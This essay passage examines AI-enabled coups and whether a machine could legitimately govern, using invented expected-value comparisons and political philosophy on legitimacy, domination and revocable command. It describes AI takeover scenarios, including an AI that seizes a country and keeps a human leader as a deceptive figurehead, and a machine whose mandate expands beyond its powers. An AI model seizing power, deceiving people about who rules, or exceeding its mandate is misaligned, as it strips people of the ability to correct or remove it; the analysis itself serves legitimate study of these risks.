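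Solving alignment might not prevent a coup, and could make one more likely. Filan observed that a president with a loyal robot army would be relying on successful alignment. Davidson answered that the president only has to believe the robots are loyal. If they aren't, the coup may still succeed, and the AI may later replace the president. Better alignment would then change who ended up in charge rather than prevent the coup. Davidson accepted that the risk would rise if everyone knew alignment had been solved, because a president who knew it hadn't been solved would be foolish to hand the army over to AI.

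### When preventing a coup could backfire

Davidson and his colleagues wrote that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter answered that, on those numbers, a coup might be good news. Suppose AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and human takeover would destroy 10%. If the chance of AI takeover is 30%, avoiding a coup would preserve 70% of that value on average, while a coup that ended the race to build AI would preserve 90%. Such a coup would preserve more value on average whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

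The best reply was that if AIs take over a country and then hand it to the person who gave the orders, alignment is probably working quite well. The chance of AI takeover in that world might have been only 5%. In that case, the future would have kept 95% of its value without the coup, so the coup made things worse.

That reply depends on the AI handing over power to the human leader. It might instead keep the leader as a figurehead for a few years, because other governments would rather negotiate with a person. Both the leader and outsiders would then think a human had taken over.

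### Putting numbers on the two rulers

An invented calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a human dictator is equally likely to produce a future worth 50 or one worth 10, so the average is 30. An AI ruler produces a future worth 80 with probability q and one worth 5 otherwise. Its average is

80q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 75q

This is more than 30 only if q is above one third. At q = 20%, the AI is worth 20, so the dictator is the better choice. The AI is much better at q = 60%, where it is worth 50.

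Nobody can measure q. It is the chance that an AI has good values given that it has seized power, and no AI has ever ruled a country. Even an excellent estimate for AIs in general would not be enough. Suppose 90% of AIs have good values, but those with bad values are 30 times as likely to seize power. Then

q = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 30) ≈ 23%

and the dictator is preferable. If the bad ones are only ten times as likely to seize power, q is about 47% and the AI is preferable. The dictator's 50–50 odds are no better founded, because history's dictators all needed other people.

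The scale is just as much of a problem. The table changes one value at a time and leaves everything else as it was.

| Assumption | Dictator's average | AI's good and bad outcomes | AI is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 30 | 80 and 5 | q is above 33% |
| A bad dictator tortures people on a vast scale (−100 instead of 10) | −25 | 80 and 5 | always |
| A bad AI causes extinction, counted as −100 | 30 | 80 and −100 | q is above 72% |
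| A good AI is worth only 40, because people no longer govern themselves | 30 | 40 and 5 | q is above 71% |

Two people could agree on every probability and still choose different rulers, because one fears extinction most and the other fears cruelty most. More evidence about AI would help them estimate q, but they would still have to judge how much worse extinction is than a century of tyranny.

### What the comparison leaves out

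In both kinds of takeover, people lose the ability to remove their ruler. Davidson asks which would be less bad and doesn't suggest that either would be a good way to run a country, so someone can fully agree with Davidson and still reject machine rule. Suppose accountable human government, with elections and courts that still work, is worth 60 on the same invented scale. An AI with q = 50% would be worth 42.5, which is better than the dictator but worse than the elected government. The AI would need a q above 73% to be better than the elected government.

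The debate doesn't prove that machine rule would be bad, either. An AI's seizure of power would show that its training had failed, but its appointment by a parliament would not. One LessWrong commenter imagined a guardian AI with a fixed term, after which people could choose a different model or abolish the post. Another thought power couldn't corrupt an unchanging model, which would be an advantage. The fixed-term proposal is much better than a takeover, but it still has the commitment problem, since the AI would have to keep its promise to leave.

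A defender of machine rule could also argue that accountable government won't survive the arrival of powerful AI, so today's democracies are too optimistic a standard for human rule. This is the most useful argument the debate offers for machine rule. If there is a 50% chance that elected government turns into a dictatorship, its value on the invented scale falls to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45, and an AI ruler is preferable once q exceeds 53%.

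But safeguards against coups would also help elected government, and people would keep the power to remove a ruler. Handing the state to a machine would also give the machine's developers an ideal opportunity to seize power. If they had secretly made it loyal to themselves, they would become the country's dictators, which machine rule was meant to prevent.

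## Would a machine that governed better have the right to govern?

Suppose a machine governs better than people do. It makes fewer factual and instrumental errors than any cabinet, its goals are good, and it serves no hidden interest. Most objections to machine rule then disappear, including the worry about who operates it. But the machine would still need a right to make laws that people have to obey.

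About 2,400 years ago Plato faced the same question about people. In the *Republic* he argued that philosophers should be kings, and compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. A common reply is that a navigator knows how to reach a port but the passengers choose the port. On this view, experts would correct factual and instrumental errors and leave questions of value to everyone else. Plato wouldn't have accepted this, because he thought his philosophers would understand goodness itself and so would also know which goals to choose. The imagined machine resembles them, so a convincing reply has to work even against a ruler who knows the right goals.

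David Estlund, a contemporary defender of democracy, argues against epistocracy, which is government by those who know most rather than by equal votes. According to the philosopher Mulligan, Estlund concedes that epistocracy might lead to better political outcomes but objects that knowing better doesn't make anyone the boss. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses Estlund's name for the mistake of thinking it does, the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a dentist may know exactly what you should eat without having any right to make you eat it.

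Something else has to turn expertise into authority. Estlund thinks it must be a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and that they disagree too much about good government to accept anyone's claim to be wise enough to rule. Mulligan answers that objections of this kind would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. This is a serious problem for the demand for general acceptance, but being an expert is still different from being a boss. A dentist has no right to control what you keep in your fridge, even if philosophers never agree on what a right to rule requires.

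### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies Estlund's worry to algorithms. He starts with a tempting argument for epistocracy. It holds that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure led to them, and that some people are better at finding the better ones, so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. If an algorithm takes those people's place, the same reasoning supports machine rule. Danaher objects to this argument in three steps.

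1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Instrumentalists would reject the first step, because they judge a procedure only by its results. Proceduralists judge it by how it treats people. Danaher combines the two views. Instrumentalism alone would let a court treat witnesses cruelly whenever this led to more accurate verdicts, and proceduralism alone would accept a respectful process that reliably ended in disaster. The combined view is plausible, but it makes the "must" in the first step too strong, because good enough results could outweigh participation and understanding.

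Danaher thinks taxpayers should be able to examine and criticize the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, because taxpayers are moral equals whom the state is coercing. They need to know more than that the program exists and what it is for, but they don't need to follow every line of code.

He illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that government could become like this, for three reasons. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many algorithms. Programmers often can't tell why a program that learned its rules from data gave a particular answer. And each new algorithm interacts with many others, so understanding one may explain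 little. A language model's fluent account of its reasoning doesn't solve this, because the account may be wrong.

### Refusing the algorithms or living with them

Danaher thinks a country that refused to use opaque algorithms would give up morally important benefits. An understaffed tax office could use such algorithms to catch evasion that deprives public services of money. A carefully designed program might also be less biased than the officials who now decide whom to search or investigate.

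The alternative is to keep the algorithms and help people to understand them. Danaher considers four ways of doing this and finds that each fails on its own:

- The law could require human review. Nobody can usefully review a system that nobody can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, everyone else has to trust the specialists, which is epistocracy again.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's reasoning, but a modest improvement would still leave them unable to follow a process that uses billions of pieces of data.
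- Citizens could record officials with their own cameras and devices. This would give them more data, but not an understanding of the algorithm.
- Everyone could have a personal AI assistant. Someone else would have to design it, though, and the experience of chess suggests that people might simply defer to it. In teams of one person and one computer, top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

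He thinks a legal right to review combined with some form of enhancement might solve the problem, but he doubts that the technology will arrive in time.

### Does an opaque ruler wrong anyone?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks this argument is too simple, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of duties or rights. A secret court, for example, wrongs a defendant because judges owe defendants reasons and defendants have a right to answer them. A farmer ruined by a storm has no such complaint, because a storm owes nobody reasons. Volkov argues that algorithms don't seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards we use for human rulers don't apply to them with quite the same force. This implies that critics of machine rule need new arguments, not that machine rule is legitimate.

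Volkov seems right that opacity isn't wrong in itself, but it is less clear that the duties lapse when a machine makes the decision. If a program orders the demolition of a house, people still send the bulldozer, and they owe the owner a reason. Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view when it held that responsibility stays with the officials who use Diella. The comparison with a storm would fit better if machines also enforced the orders and no official remained to answer for them, but few people would find that government more legitimate.

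Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also treats opacity as a defect, but uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy in that sense. Abiri cites social media as a precedent. It let far more people speak in public, but they still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules.

Believing that a ruler is rightful doesn't make the ruler rightful, since a tyrant can be popular. But Abiri's remedies would also partly meet Danaher's demand. A government could publish stable principles for what its system will and won't do, explain every serious decision in a plain letter, and let people challenge the result before an impartial reviewer. None of this requires anyone to trace every step of the machine's reasoning.

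### What a people achieves for itself

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI. One objection, from Kogelmann's *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022), is that there is no way to identify the politically competent. That is less of a problem with a machine, because researchers can score thousands of its forecasts, though the scores wouldn't show whether its goals were right.

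Another objection to giving more power to people who know a lot about politics is that they may have other traits that spoil their judgement. They might be richer than average, for example, and underestimate the harm of cutting benefits. Gibbons's *Are there demographic objections to democracy?* discusses this objection and argues that it also counts against democracy. By definition, it doesn't apply to a machine with no hidden interests. Extra votes for graduates would also insult citizens by ranking some above others. Machine rule would avoid this because all citizens would be equally powerless.

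Donahue thinks epistocracy has a deeper flaw, which machine rule shares. It gives a people, as opposed to individuals, too little opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose a country's citizens win a ban on child labour after decades of campaigns, strikes and votes. They have done something admirable together. If a machine had imposed the same law, the children would be just as safe, but the ban wouldn't be the people's achievement. A more capable machine wouldn't remove this objection, because it would leave even less for the people to do.

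But children kept working during those decades. If a machine could have ended child labour in the first year, delaying the ban so that adults could achieve it themselves would have been monstrous. Collective achievement has value, but it is a poor reason to prolong a grave injustice. Donahue's objection is stronger against a permanent handover, after which a people could never again make important decisions for itself, right or wrong.

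### Authorization

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) describes a hypothetical country that builds a policy-making AI called Landru. Landru's policies are better than the politicians' and closer to what the public wants. The politicians start copying them, and eventually a referendum hands all policy to Landru. Slater thinks something important is then missing, because the public no longer authorizes the decisions.

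Slater compares this to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably object, even if they would have ordered the same furniture. If the employer had delegated such decisions, the assistant would have done no wrong, but the employer still wouldn't have made the decision. Slater connects this to autonomy, which he understands partly as being the author of one's own life, and argues that a people can also have or lack autonomy.

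The public must have a regular say, not just a single referendum, because autonomy has to last. It must also know enough about the policies, and the reasons behind them, to be responsible for the results. Slater therefore wants any such AI to be explainable to at least some people, who could explain its reasons to the rest.

Even regular votes wouldn't mean that everyone had authorized the machine. If 51% of voters renew its mandate, the other 49% have a ruler they rejected. The same is true of elected governments, and Estlund doubts that anyone has shown how democracy could avoid ruling people against their will. He calls this the "Holy Grail" of democratic theory. So if regular, informed votes are enough to authorize a parliament, they could also authorize a machine, provided that a vote against it would remove it.

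### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to a republican tradition that defines freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their life. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill. Rost points out that by Pettit's standard even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it.

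A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter disagreed, arguing that most people already have hardly any political power and might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent ruler. This is quite plausible, since safe streets and a good hospital probably give most people more choices than one vote among millions does. A republican can accept all of this and reply that people would have those choices only as long as the ruler allowed them.

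The strength of the republican complaint depends partly on whether the ruler could change. Human masters die, lose their tempers and run short of money. If we could be certain that a machine would always be kind, depending on it would be more like depending on the climate, and the complaint would be much weaker. But even if a machine serves no hidden interest today, its next update could change that, and the only protection is the power to remove the machine.

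### Two thousand lives a year

Instrumentalists find much of this self-indulgent. If a machine's decisions would save lives, they ask, why should people die for the sake of a procedure? In an invented example, 10,000 people in one country die each year after calling an ambulance. A machine could move the ambulances around minute by minute, for reasons too complex for anyone to follow. Everyone accepts the forecast that this would reduce the deaths to 8,000 a year, with 500 more in remote districts and 2,500 fewer elsewhere.

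The plan involves a value judgement, since it sacrifices some people in remote places to save more people elsewhere. But if a remote death counts v times as much as any other, the benefit is 2,500 − 500v, which is positive as long as v is below 5. Few people would set v that high, so disagreement about values does little to help opponents of the plan.

If parliament debates the plan for three months, about 500 people will die whom the machine would have saved. If there is a 10% chance that parliament rejects it, the expected loss is 200 lives a year. Appeals to autonomy are also less persuasive than usual, because a patient may refuse a life-saving operation when the life at stake is their own, but voters who reject the ambulance plan are mostly risking other people's lives.

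The instrumentalist is right that this country should adopt the plan, and that it would be indefensible to wait until everyone understood the machine's reasoning. People already take medicines that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. The country could run the plan for a month in half of its districts, chosen at random. The expected number of deaths is about 333 in those districts and 417 in the others, a difference of 83 before rounding. Chance would typically shift that difference by about 27, so a month would probably be enough to show that the plan worked. During that month, about 83 people would die who would have lived if every district had used the plan.

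It doesn't follow that the machine has the right to impose the plan on parliament. If parliament would probably accept good advice, the power to overrule it saves 200 lives a year in this example, not 2,000. That is still a lot, and it could justify a law putting the machine in charge of ambulances, with parliament keeping the power to take back control.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports this limited conclusion. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its orders helps people do what they already have reason to do. Ambulance crews already have reason to save lives, and following the machine's orders helps them save more. But Rost notes that Raz's theory also requires that people be able to judge the authority's record for themselves.

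Rost considers instrumentalism the strongest case for AI rule, but thinks it leads to a regress when the machine is far more capable than people. Citizens have to evaluate the machine's results independently, which requires good measures of success, and perhaps only the machine can tell whether those measures capture what people care about. The problem is largely absent for ambulance deaths, because anyone can count them. But it remains for schools, taxes and foreign policy, so success with ambulances wouldn't justify putting the machine in charge of them.

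### When nobody can follow the ruler

Rost argues more broadly that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but could not base a sentence on it alone. COMPAS was opaque because its developer kept the formula secret, and disclosure could have fixed that. Neither disclosure nor better tools would help if people couldn't understand a superintelligence's reasoning even with full access to it.

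Under those conditions, safeguards that normally back each other up could fail together. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its governor, check its record on inflation and choose a different governor next time. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, all these checks would weaken at once because each depends on people's ability to evaluate what it does.

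Rost applies six standards to a fairly modest proposal, in which a superintelligence has a limited mandate that people must periodically renew, and people can override its decisions. The proposal has structural failures on four of the standards. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, the tendency of the mandate to expand and the dependence on a single system. He thinks the other two, legitimacy and domination, need new political theory.

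The machine's mandate could expand without anyone breaking a rule. A parliament pleased with how it ran the ambulances might give it the hospitals too. In an epidemic the machine might exceed its powers, do well, and have its actions approved afterwards. It would also be hard to say where its task ended, since ambulances depend on roads and roads depend on the budget. Voters might approve each step and still end up with a government they had never chosen as a whole.

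Rost anticipates the objection that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superhuman ruler. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union. This is only half convincing, because standards that are fair to human institutions can still be unfair to a machine, as Volkov suspects. Rost's better reply is that we should ask whether each failure to meet a standard reveals a problem with the machine or a gap in the theory. He accepts that some may be gaps in the theory.

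### From finding errors to deciding

The case for machine rule is that because a machine can find our errors, it should make our decisions. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, gives a reason to be wary of that inference. He regards disagreement as a way for a society to detect errors. In the same controversy, one person sees a safety risk, another a threat to civil rights, another an economic opportunity and another a failing institution. No single point of view catches everything, so he wants AI to help people with different outlooks understand one another rather than act as a "sovereign optimizer".

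This is a theory rather than an experimental result, and it doesn't apply to an imagined machine that misses no errors. Any real machine will miss some. If it only reports errors, the people who notice the ones it missed can still act, but if it also makes the decisions, they have less power to act and less reason to keep looking.

Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that anyone who governs through algorithms must have justified aims, legitimate procedures and the authority to use that power. Skill at finding errors might help a machine meet the first condition, but it does little to make its procedures legitimate or give it authority.

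### Advice, veto and command

A state could give a machine quite different amounts of power.

| Power | What the machine can do | What people can still do | In the ambulance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend | Accept or reject anything | Parliament decides whether to adopt the plan |
| Veto | Block decisions, but not make them | Choose among the options it allows | It can stop a worse plan but can't introduce its own |
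| Revocable command | Decide within a mandate | Overrule it or end the mandate | It runs the ambulances until parliament takes them back |
| Final command | Decide without appeal | Protest | It runs the ambulances whatever parliament says |

If a machine only advises, people keep their authority, at least formally. But its advice can still amount to commands if parliament approves every recommendation because nobody can question it.

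A veto seems to suit a machine that is good at finding errors, and a veto over starting wars has obvious appeal. Constitutional courts already have a similar power, though they use it on published grounds and people can amend the constitution. But a veto preserves the status quo, which may be bad. In the ambulance example, the 2,000 preventable deaths a year would continue. A machine that could block any budget could also determine the budget by rejecting every alternative, and a veto over military action could stop a country from defending itself.

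Limits on a machine's power also do more harm the further its abilities exceed ours. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the colonies. If they may take only actions that ants would recognize, they can lead infected ants away but can't use a fungicide, and many colonies still collapse. In another version, the humans can act freely but have a built-in desire to kill anteaters. They breed anteaters on huge farms to kill them, and some of the anteaters eat ants before they are killed.

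The fungus case supports the instrumentalist, because the ants die of restrictions meant to protect them. The farm case doesn't count against a machine with good goals, because the humans in it had bad ones. But good goals may not be enough. In another version, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics and space travel, and its members can't agree. Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory arrangement.

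People governed by a machine would be better placed than the ants as long as they could run a trial and count the deaths. In tasks where they can, revocable command would bring most of the benefits of machine rule, and regular votes could give it roughly the authority that public agencies have now. Final command, which nobody could revoke, would add very little. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that parliament wrongly takes the ambulances back for a year, causing 2,000 extra deaths. Final command would prevent this, saving an average of 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 lives a year. But a bad machine that nobody could remove might cause 10,000 extra deaths a year. Final command would then be the worse choice if the chance of a bad machine were above about 0.4%, and nobody knows how to test a machine's values that precisely.
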